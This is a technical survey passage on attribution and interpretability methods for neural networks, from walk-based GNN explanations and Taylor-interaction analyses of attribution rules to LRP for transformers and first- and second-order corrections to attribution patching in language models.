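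The clearest test of the walks themselves is on SchNet, a GNN that predicts molecular properties from atom types and the distances between atoms. Its structure permits only LRP-0, so GNN-LRP and GNN-GI are identical. Using walks raised the activation score from 10.39 to 10.47 for a molecule's energy, and from 0.87 to 1.09 for its dipole moment. The larger gain for the dipole moment may be due to longer interactions between atoms.

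Choosing one node at a time puts walk scores at a disadvantage, because two nodes that matter only together each look useless alone. To reduce this problem, Schnake and colleagues instead chose a node by its total score at regular intervals. The tests mainly measure whether the explanation orders the nodes well, so a method could double all its scores and still choose the same nodes at every greedy step of the activation task.

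Gui and colleagues later compared GNN-GI and GNN-LRP with their own method, FlowX, on nine datasets. Removing the highest-scoring edges changed the prediction more for FlowX than for the other two methods, but they used a version of FlowX trained to find edges whose removal has this effect, which gave it an advantage. They also converted all explanations to edge scores, which discarded the information that distinguishes walks from edges.

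### Walks in sentences and molecules

The sentiment GNN takes a sentence as input in the form of a tree of grammatical dependencies between its words. For a sentence containing "didn't like", Schnake and colleagues compared the GNN with a simpler model that ignores the order and connections of words. The simpler model counted "like" as positive evidence, but the GNN, which combined it with the words before it, did not. An explanation by single words could have shown this difference, but the walks also show which neighbouring words the GNN used. Because this is only one sentence and the GNN's accuracy was about 77%, the example doesn't establish how reliably the GNN handles negation.

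In the chemistry experiment, they trained SchNet on 110,000 small molecules and applied GNN-LRP to 1,000 of them. They defined the energy so that a high value means a molecule is hard to break apart. The average contribution of a bond rose from single to double to triple bonds, as a chemist would expect. The network never receives bond types as input, so it must have learned the difference from the atoms and the distances between them.

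An explanation is plausible when it agrees with the textbook, but disagreement can be hard to interpret. In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025) used walk scores to compare SchNet with PaiNN, a newer network for the same task. Among atoms close enough to be bonded, the interaction between two nitrogen atoms was the strongest in SchNet's energy predictions and the weakest in PaiNN's. The researchers could not determine which result was closer to the real chemistry. The two networks may really work differently, or the scores may differ because of how the LRP rules treat each architecture.

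### One pass per walk

The masked procedure follows one walk at a time, so a full explanation requires a forward and a backward pass for every walk. Walks that differ only in their starting node can share these passes, because one backward pass computes the gradient for all the initial features. If each node in a graph of 20 nodes has three neighbours and a self-connection, a walk can continue in four ways at every layer. This gives 1,280 walks through three layers, about 82,000 through six and 21 million through ten. Gui and colleagues put the number of walks at no more than the order of $|E|\,d^{\,T-1}$, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $d$ the largest number of edges leaving a node.

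Schnake and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. One is to merge nodes into larger units, find the important walks between these units, and refine only those walks. For VGG-16, they ignored the intermediate steps within each block of layers and used masks that selected many locations at once, spaced far enough apart not to share any inputs. This reduced the work to 49 backward passes per block.

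Another shortcut is to abandon a partial walk when its relevance falls below a threshold. This can miss important walks, because the relevance of a partial walk is the sum of the relevances of all its continuations. If the only two continuations score $+5$ and $-5$, the partial walk scores zero and the search never reaches either. Esders and colleagues mention later algorithms that reduce the computational complexity from exponential to polynomial.

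## Which Taylor terms an attribution keeps, 2020–2026

GNN-LRP scores whole walks, so it doesn't have to divide a walk's score among its nodes. Most attribution methods give each input one score, and they differ in how they divide the effects that inputs produce jointly. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods by expanding the network to high order and identifying which terms each score includes. Deng and colleagues extended the comparison to fourteen methods in 2021, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) revised the theory in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*.

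### Sorting and sharing out the terms

An expansion at a reference point $\tilde x$ consists of terms such as $c\,(x_1-\tilde x_1)^2(x_2-\tilde x_2)$, a constant times powers of some inputs' displacements. The 2020 paper sorts them into first-order terms, higher-order terms in a single input, and interaction terms in several inputs. The 2023 version merges the first two groups into an independent effect $\psi_i$ for each input:

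$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\sum_i \psi_i+\sum_{|S|\ge 2} J_S .$$

$J_S$ is the sum of all Taylor terms that contain exactly the inputs in $S$. An attribution method is then a rule for how much of each effect to assign to each input.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier whose score for "study room" is $3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the output is 5, of which 3 is the book's independent effect and 2 is the interaction among the three objects. Occlusion gives the book a score of 5, because removing the book removes both effects. The Shapley value of an input is the change in output when that input is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs. It gives the book 3 plus a third of the interaction, or 3.67.

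The table lists four of the rules for a reference of zero, where $\kappa_i$ is the power of input $i$ in a term. The last two columns apply the rules to two functions at $(2,3)$.

| Method | What input $i$ receives from a term containing it | $x_1x_2 = 6$ | $x_1^2x_2 = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The whole term | $(6,6)$ | $(12,12)$ |
| Shapley value | An equal share | $(3,3)$ | $(6,6)$ |
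| Integrated gradients | A share proportional to $\kappa_i$ | $(3,3)$ | $(8,4)$ |
| Gradient × input | $\kappa_i$ times the term | $(6,6)$ | $(24,12)$ |

The last row follows from differentiating each term. Deng and colleagues describe gradient × input differently, as the first-order part of an expansion at the *input*. For the product, that expansion gives

$$f(2,3)-f(0,0)=6+6-6 ,$$

where the two positive terms are first-order and the last is the interaction. In this account, gradient × input leaves out an interaction of $-6$. In an expansion at zero, it counts an interaction of $+6$ twice. The scores are the same, so whether a method "ignores interactions" depends on where one makes the expansion.

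Occlusion shows the same ambiguity, because two correct derivations give different results. The 2020 paper expands at the input and finds that occlusion ignores interactions. The 2023 paper expands at the reference and finds that occlusion credits each interaction in full to every input involved.

The methods that propagate scores backwards mostly fit the same scheme. LRP-$\varepsilon$ belongs in the same group as gradient × input, which it approximates in a ReLU network. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does in each layer what integrated gradients does for the whole network. The $z^+$ rule of DTD gives nothing to inputs with negative contributions. It gives inputs with positive contributions their own effects and shares of their interactions, as well as the effects of the inputs with negative contributions.

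### What counts as a good division

The 2023 paper proposes three principles. The scores should cover nearly all the Taylor terms, no input should receive part of an effect it isn't involved in, and the shares of each effect should add up to the whole. Deng and colleagues find that gradient × input, LRP-$\varepsilon$ and Grad-CAM break the first principle by keeping only first-order terms. DTD and the $\alpha\beta$ rule break the second. Occlusion breaks the third, and occluding whole patches of an image breaks the second as well, since every pixel in a patch gets the same score.

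Integrated gradients, expected gradients, the Shapley value, Deep SHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over several random references, and Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer.

These verdicts are less firm than they look. If we expand gradient × input at zero, it covers every term and satisfies the first principle, but breaks the third by counting terms more than once. Grad-CAM was judged to satisfy all the principles in 2021, because it explains only the simple classifier above the last convolutional layer, but it failed in 2023. The principles also changed. The earlier papers required an unbiased reference, one about equally far from the input in every dimension, because a black reference image gives black pixels a score of zero even if they make up the object. The 2023 version drops this requirement, although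 the problem remains.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can satisfy the principles without being ideal. The principles are mostly a stricter form of conservation, applied to each effect separately instead of to the total. They exclude the uniform heatmap, which gives irrelevant pixels a share of everything, but do not specify how to divide an interaction among the inputs involved.

### Checks on MNIST and ImageNet

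To test the derivations, Deng and colleagues computed the scores in the usual way and again from the Taylor formulas, keeping only terms up to second order. In the 2020 paper, they did this for a second-order polynomial and two three-layer networks with sigmoid activations, one fully connected and one convolutional, all trained on MNIST. The table shows the average relative difference between the two sets of scores, using squared lengths.

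| | Polynomial | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| Occlusion, 4 × 4 patches | 0 | 2.00% | 35.93% |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 0 | 2.35% | 32.76% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12% | 3.50% | 40.29% |

The 0.12% comes from approximating the integral numerically. The large errors for the convolutional network come from the expansion, whose remainder averaged 42% of the change in output, compared with 8.4% for the fully connected network. Two orders are therefore too few even for a small convolutional network, and Deng and colleagues think higher orders generally take too much computation. The 2023 paper repeated the test without the convolutional network, using references made by adding random noise to the input, and all the errors were below 3%. This confirms the algebra for models that a quadratic function fits well, but gives little evidence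 about larger networks.

Infidelity is the average squared error when one predicts changes in the output from the scores. Adding the second-order terms reduced it from 0.48 to 0.27 for the sigmoid convolutional network, but only from 0.84 to 0.75 for one with softplus activations. Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU, so the softplus result is probably the better guide to how much a ReLU network would improve.

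Deng and colleagues also compared methods by how many principles each satisfies. On MNIST, methods that satisfied more of them tended to have lower infidelity. On ImageNet, they tested how well each method located the object in a photograph. If the object's bounding box contained $n$ pixels, they measured what fraction of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside it, using only images in which the box covered less than 33% of the area. For the networks VGG-16 and VGG-19, methods that satisfied all three principles did "a bit better on average".

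That is weak support for the principles. The 2020 comparison covered only six methods, and they differ in many ways besides the number of principles they satisfy. Also, if a network relies on the background, a faithful attribution would score badly on the ImageNet test.

### What the theory loses for ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no higher-order Taylor terms. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the theory for softplus networks gives insight into ReLU networks. How much the missing terms matter depends on the method.

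For occlusion and the Shapley value, it costs nothing. The 2023 paper proves that each interaction equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that requires only the network's outputs:

$$J_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(x_T),$$

where $x_T$ keeps the inputs in $T$ and sets the others to their reference values. The neuron $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 if either input is zero. Its whole output is therefore an interaction, although its Taylor series at zero has no terms at all. The rules for sharing it out still work, and give $(1,1)$ for occlusion and $(0.5,0.5)$ for the Shapley value.

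Integrated gradients also gives $(0.5,0.5)$ here, but the rule of dividing a term according to its powers no longer explains why, because there are no powers. Smoothing the neuron only partly fixes this. Softplus equals 4.02 at 4, but its Taylor expansion at zero gives 3.36, 4.78, 3.06 and 5.29 there when stopped at orders 4, 6, 8 and 10. The series converges only within a distance of $\pi$ from zero, and this distance shrinks as the smooth function gets closer to a ReLU. So when the reference is far from the input, adding terms can make the approximation worse.

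The objection to DTD doesn't hold for ReLU neurons. In the 2023 version, it concerns the effects that inputs with negative contributions have among themselves. If the bias is zero or less, a neuron that receives only those inputs outputs 0, as it does at a reference of zero. Every effect that the $z^+$ rule supposedly assigns to the wrong input is therefore zero.

But the $z^+$ rule can satisfy the three principles in each layer and still give wrong scores for the whole network. In the copying network from the tests of faithfulness, the first neuron of each layer computes $\max(0,2a_1+a_2-s)$ and outputs 1 at $(1,1,2)$. The rule gives $a_1$ two thirds and $a_2$ one third. These are the scores we get if $a_1$ receives its own effect of 2, its interaction of $-2$ with $s$, and two thirds of the three-way interaction of 1, while $a_2$ receives its own effect of 1, its interaction of $-1$ with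 $s$, and the remaining third. This division satisfies all three principles, yet after ten such layers, half the credit goes to an input that has no effect on the output. Deng and colleagues analyse every backward method except LRP-$\varepsilon$ one layer at a time, so their approval of DeepLIFT Rescale and Deep SHAP doesn't extend to whole networks either.

### Why the division is a convention

For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the output is 6 with both inputs present and 0 in the other three cases, where one or both are removed. The inputs therefore produce 6 together and nothing separately. The splits $(3,3)$, $(6,0)$ and $(1,5)$ are all consistent with these four outputs. Choosing between them requires a further rule, which the person who wants the explanation must supply.

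The Shapley value gives equal shares to inputs with interchangeable roles, which seems fair, but the shares depend on what counts as one input. In the study-room example, treating the desk and lamp as a single object raises the book's share of the interaction from a third to a half, and its score from 3.67 to 4, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Integrated gradients depends on how the inputs are encoded. It divides $x_1^2x_2=12$ into 8 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. If we record the first input as its square, $u=x_1^2$, the function becomes $u\,x_2$ and each input gets 6.

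In 2021, Deng and colleagues called both ways of dividing an interaction "reasonable in logic" and suggested choosing according to the task. In their example, the inputs are business partners who invest 10, 2 and 1, and their profit, $x_1x_2^2+x_1^3x_2+x_1^2x_2x_3^2$, is 2,240. Integrated gradients gives the first two partners 1,593 and 567, while the Shapley value gives them 1,087 each. Deng and colleagues preferred integrated gradients here because whoever invests more deserves a higher return. For images they preferred the Shapley value, since a bright pixel doesn't deserve more credit than a dark one.

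However, integrated gradients divides a term among its inputs in proportion to their powers, regardless of their values. For $x_1^3x_2$ at $(2,10)$, it gives three quarters of the output to the first input, although the second is five times as large. It always divides $x_1x_2$ equally. With a black reference image, both integrated gradients and the Shapley value give a black pixel a score of zero, because replacing it with the reference changes nothing, so the advice about images is about the choice of reference.

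### Choosing the shares by optimisation

In *TaylorPODA*, Tang, Esnaola and colleagues (2025) object to fixed rules for dividing interactions as arbitrary when one knows little about the model. Their three postulates, precision, federation and zero-discrepancy, together require that each input feature receive only terms that involve it and that the method distribute every term exactly once. TaylorPODA satisfies these postulates but leaves the shares of each interaction adjustable, a property they call adaptation. It chooses the shares separately for each input by minimising the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP).

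To compute this curve, one restores the inputs in order of importance and records how far the prediction still is from the original one. Take $x_1x_2+x_1$ at $(2,3)$, where the output is 8, and let zero stand for a removed input. Restoring $x_1$ first gives an output of 2 and an error of 6, while restoring $x_2$ first gives an output of 0 and an error of 8. The best explanation therefore ranks $x_1$ first. If $x_1$ receives a fraction $w$ of the interaction, the scores are

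$$\big(2+6w,\ \ 6(1-w)\big),$$

and any $w$ above one third produces this ranking. The Shapley value's choice of one half is already optimal, and so is giving $x_1$ everything. For $x_1x_2$ alone, both orders have the same error and AUP expresses no preference.

Optimising AUP can improve the ranking of the inputs, but it doesn't find the correct size of each input's share. Tang and colleagues describe TaylorPODA's results as competitive with occlusion, LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) and two methods based on Shapley values. Since TaylorPODA optimises AUP, a low AUP is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, and other tests should count for more.

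### Counting only connected groups of nodes

For a graph, the inputs can be nodes, and removing one deletes its edges as well. Computing a Shapley value then means running the network on many groups of nodes that are no longer connected, which may look nothing like the graphs it was trained on. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, avoid this with an idea from Myerson's work in game theory. They replace the network's output on a group $T$ with the sum of its outputs on the connected parts $R$ of that group:

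$$f_E(T)=\sum_{R} f(R).$$

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of $f_E$. Their Myerson-Taylor index extends it to interactions between nodes. The second-order version scores a pair of nodes in a graph with $n$ nodes by

$$\Psi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T}\frac{f_E(T\cup\{i,j\})-f_E(T\cup\{i\})-f_E(T\cup\{j\})+f_E(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}},$$

where $T$ runs over all groups without $i$ and $j$. The numerator is the extra output from adding both nodes together instead of separately. Each single node is scored by its output alone minus the output for an empty graph. The index resembles a Taylor expansion that stops at second order, except that the pairs also absorb the interactions of three or more nodes, so nothing is left over.

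Bui and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that satisfies five axioms, which they adapted from those behind the Myerson value and the Shapley-Taylor index (the same formula with $f$ in place of $f_E$). The proof does not establish whether the axioms suit a given network.

Suppose three nodes form a chain A–B–C, and a network outputs 1 whenever A and C are both present, with or without B, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns the whole output to the pair A and C. The Myerson-Taylor index gives a third to each of the three pairs, because A and C are connected only through B. B gets credit even though removing it doesn't change the output. Crediting B is sensible if the network outputs 1 for A and C alone only because a graph of two isolated nodes is unlike its training data, but it is a mistake if the network detects A and C separately.

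Bui and colleagues compare $f_E$ to message passing, which also links only connected nodes. But the readout combines all the nodes. If it adds up one number per node, the network's output on a disconnected graph is already the sum over its parts, and the two indices agree. They can differ if the readout takes an average or feeds the sum into another nonlinear layer.

Considering only connected groups also saves computation. A chain of 20 nodes has 210 connected groups, compared with more than a million groups in total. There is no saving in a graph where every node is linked to every other, and in other graphs the number of connected groups can still grow exponentially with the number of nodes, so Bui and colleagues estimate the index from random samples.

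MAGE, the explainer by Bui and colleagues, computes the pair scores once and then searches for several separate connected groups of nodes that interact strongly within each group. It maximises the absolute size of the groups' total scores, so it can also find a group that lowers the output. On ten datasets, which included molecules, images and sentences, Bui and colleagues report gains in explanation accuracy of up to 27.55% over the best of seven other explainers. This improvement reflects the search for groups as well as the index.

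## Correcting first-order estimates in transformers, 2022–2026

Products of inputs, which attribution methods can divide only by convention, occur in every attention layer of a transformer, the architecture of current language models. A transformer represents each word or image patch by a vector, called a token. Each layer adds an update to this vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a scaling constant, an attention layer computes the update for token $j$ as

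$$y_j=\sum_i A_{ji}\,v_i,\qquad A_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{i'}\exp(q_j\cdot k_{i'})} .$$

The queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$ are linear functions of the tokens. The softmax on the right turns the scores $q_j\cdot k_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

### Why relevance gets lost or multiplied

Without the softmax, attention would multiply three quantities that each depend on the tokens, so by Euler's identity, gradient × input would add up to three times the output. The softmax means the function has no single degree, so dividing by a constant doesn't correct the total.

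Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the token by a positive number doesn't change the output (apart from a tiny stabilising constant). Because the output has degree 0 in the token, the gradient × input scores at the layer's input add up to zero, whatever the rest of the network computes.

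A simplified version divides a vector by its length and outputs the first entry. At $(3,4)$ the length is 5 and the output is 0.6.

| | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Length held fixed at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The middle row shows the correction that Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, they hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed and propagate relevance only through the values. This makes the attention and normalisation layers linear, so LRP conserves relevance through them. But holding the length fixed gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though removing $x_2$ raises the output to 1.

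Treating attention weights as fixed has the same drawback. If a head (one of several attention units in a layer) attends equally to two tokens with values 4 and 0, its output is 2, and the explanation attributes all of it to the first token. Removing the second token would shift all attention to the first and raise the output to 4. The explanation covers the values the head copied but not why it attended to those tokens.

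AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance through the softmax and the query–key product, so the queries and keys can receive credit. According to *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), it uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax, divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors, and passes relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. The equal division is the same convention that gives each input of $x_1x_2$ half the output.

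### HiLRP

Many vision transformers restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring patches between stages, or replace the softmax with an operation that needs less computation. AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Falling back on plain gradients where a rule is missing can make the relevance disappear at the normalisation layers. Nishankar and colleagues found that, with this fallback, the total relevance in five such networks either fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large.

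HiLRP sorts the operations into four types, each with one rule that conserves relevance. The types are linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements of tokens. For example, merging a $2\times2$ block of patches means joining four vectors end to end, normalising the result if the network does so, and multiplying by a matrix. Dividing an image into windows only rearranges the tokens, so their relevance moves with them. To cover a new architecture, one labels each module with its type. An operation outside the four types, such as the recurrent scan in state-space models, needs a separate rule.

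Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and report that only HiLRP remained valid on every family. They say that networks such as MobileViT, which normalise over the whole image, fall outside the four types and need an extension. On EfficientViT, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods.

The 97% is weak evidence of faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues note that when objects are large and centred, a fixed blob in the middle of the image scores almost perfectly on this test, and that a heatmap whose scores sum to zero can also pass. They also found that faithfulness correlation was indistinguishable from noise, because these networks often give the same answer after part of the image is masked. They therefore prefer to measure conservation, agreement with sampled Shapley values, and how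 much relevance falls inside the object. HiLRP has conservation built in, so agreement with Shapley values is the most informative of the three about faithfulness.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching directly tests which internal component of a language model produced an answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on a version with the names swapped, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so testing every component takes a lot of compute in a model with thousands of attention heads and neurons.

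Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor expansion. Let $M$ be the output score as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make. The true effect, the estimate and the error are

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta,\qquad E=\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi .$$

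$H$ is the Hessian of $M$ at $a$, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the segment from $a$ to $a+\delta$, then $|\Phi|\le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. Two forward passes, one for each sentence, and one backward pass give the estimates for all components.

Most language models use smooth activation functions, and the softmax is smooth too, so unlike ReLU networks they have useful second derivatives. The quadratic term can therefore account for much of the error in a first-order estimate. For example, when an attention head has two tokens to attend to, the first gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is its score minus the second's. The table starts from $a=-2$, where this weight is 0.12.

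| Change in $a$ | True effect | First order | Second order | Second order, in three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.370 | 0.385 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 0.630 | 2.069 | 0.920 |

The quadratic term removes almost all the error for the smaller change but makes the estimate much worse for the larger one, because the curve bends upwards at the start and flattens later. Dividing the change into three steps and recomputing the derivatives at each one mostly fixes this.

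### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for $\hat\Delta$ but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. LRP assigns an activation $a_i$ a relevance of the form $a_i\rho_i$, and relevance patching (RelP) uses $\sum_i\delta_i\rho_i$ as the estimate. Software can compute $\rho$ in an ordinary backward pass if it treats certain quantities as constants:

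- In layer normalisation, the standard deviation is constant.
- In an activation function such as GELU, which computes $z\,\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi$ the normal distribution function, the factor $\Phi(z)$ is constant.
- In a gate that multiplies two branches, half of the product is constant, which halves the gradient and corrects the double counting.

Linear layers use LRP-0. RelP's experiments did not use a special rule for attention, so gradients still passed through the softmax.

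The test compared attribution patching and RelP estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI sentences in eight models. The table shows each estimate's correlation with the measured effects for five of the models, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
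| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

An MLP is the small feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. RelP correlates better in 23 of the 24 comparisons; the exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. It needs no more passes than attribution patching, but on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, its correlations are too low for it to replace direct measurement.

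A patch from a similar sentence probably changes the direction of the residual stream more than its length, which may explain why RelP improves the estimates despite ignoring a real effect of the normalisation. In the example above, suppose a patch changes $(3,4)$ to $(-4,3)$, which also has length 5. The output falls by 1.4. Holding the length fixed predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.8. If the patch instead sets $x_2$ to zero, the output rises by 0.4. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.384, while holding the length fixed predicts no change. So RelP's rules may suit swaps between similar sentences better than deletions.

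These results are better evidence for LRP rules than most heatmaps are, because they come from comparing the estimates with the measured effects of interventions. However, they cover only one task with three sentence templates, and a correlation does not show whether the estimates have the right size.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find the features of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. They kept only the highest-scoring features, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, a method that takes several times as much computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance.

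### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the quadratic term back:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}}=\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

These methods never compute the full Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and differentiating $g\cdot\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation made by the patch, gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and repeat the calculation at each step, which cuts the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

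The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network downstream of the component. Using only the second derivative of a neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04.

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year (greater-than), and recalling a fact. The error below is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

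| Model and task | First order | One HVP | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Correcting the estimate with one Hessian-vector product (HVP) reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. On the IOI task with Pythia-410M, the correction overshot, as in the softmax example, and taking five steps fixed this.

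On factual recall, however, the error stayed between 32% and 64% in all five models tested, even with five steps. Five steps should cut the bound on the remainder to a twenty-fifth, but on Pythia-410M the error hardly changed. With enough steps, integrated gradients along the same path would recover the exact effect, yet it leaves nearly the same error. On the IOI task with Pythia-410M, increasing its steps from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. The remaining error is probably not a Taylor remainder, unless the output changes too sharply for 35 steps to capture. The estimates and the patching runs may have measured slightly different effects.

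#### What the correction costs

On Pythia-410M, computing a Hessian-vector product raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. For the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients separately for each head would take 25 GPU-days.

They say the correction takes little computation because one joint product is computed for all components, and each component's correction is read from it. But a joint product also includes interactions between components, which are not part of the effect of patching one alone. For example, if $M=a_1a_2$ and the patches change each component from 1 to 2, patching $a_1$ alone raises the output by 1, exactly as the first-order estimate predicts. The joint product would wrongly add 0.5. Avoiding this error requires a separate product for each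 component, which takes much more computation.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, $|\delta^\top H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$, to decide which estimates need correcting. In GPT-2, the score flagged a head that ranks 7th by true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

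They report that correcting only the flagged components of GPT-2 achieves 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the score contains $\delta^\top H\delta$, the same quantity as the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the score for every component can correct them all without further computation. Flagging saves computation only if the flagged components then get a more demanding treatment, such as several steps or an exact measurement.

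### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, the method of Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, requires no second derivatives. It relies on the observation that, for a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Measure a small sample exactly, drawn evenly from components with large and small estimates.
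3. Add the median error of this sample to all unmeasured estimates.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are huge. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, the median is 0.03, a sensible correction for most components, while the mean is 0.2. The sample must also be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the largest estimates instead, the result was worse than applying no shift in eight of nine settings.

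The experiments covered neurons in three MLP layers of each model, on indirect object identification (IOI), factual recall and subject–verb agreement. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer, they used 256 exact measurements per layer. The baseline used the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates, and applied no shift.

| Model | Reduction in average error | Seconds per layer |
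|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17–26% | 1.3–2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11–24% | 1.6–3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14–18% | 3.5–6.5 |

The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy needed. On the IOI task with Gemma, measurement alone took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact measurements were enough, so measurement alone was faster. On facts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target with an error of 1.2%. In a smaller comparison on Gemma, it had lower error than the HVP corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

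Errors also recur across prompts, so a separate version of the correction estimates each attention head's average error from calibration prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it saves more computation than calibration uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on the IOI task it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52%, probably because the calibration had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large. A few exact measurements on new prompts would reveal such a failure.

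### Where first order is accurate

The most favourable results come from the end of the network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies the readout, which is the last layer's output at the last token. Only the final normalisation and a linear map to the word scores follow it. Replacing the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the true effect is known. Across thirteen models and dozens of tasks, the first-order estimate differed from the true effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

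These figures do not show how accurate attribution patching is inside a network. They also use the gradient halfway between the two states, where the second-order error cancels. In the softmax example, the smaller change is actually 0.381, and the estimate is 0.393 with the midpoint gradient but 0.210 with the gradient at the starting point. Using the midpoint requires only one extra gradient per pair of inputs at the readout, but inside the network every component would need a separate run to its own midpoint.

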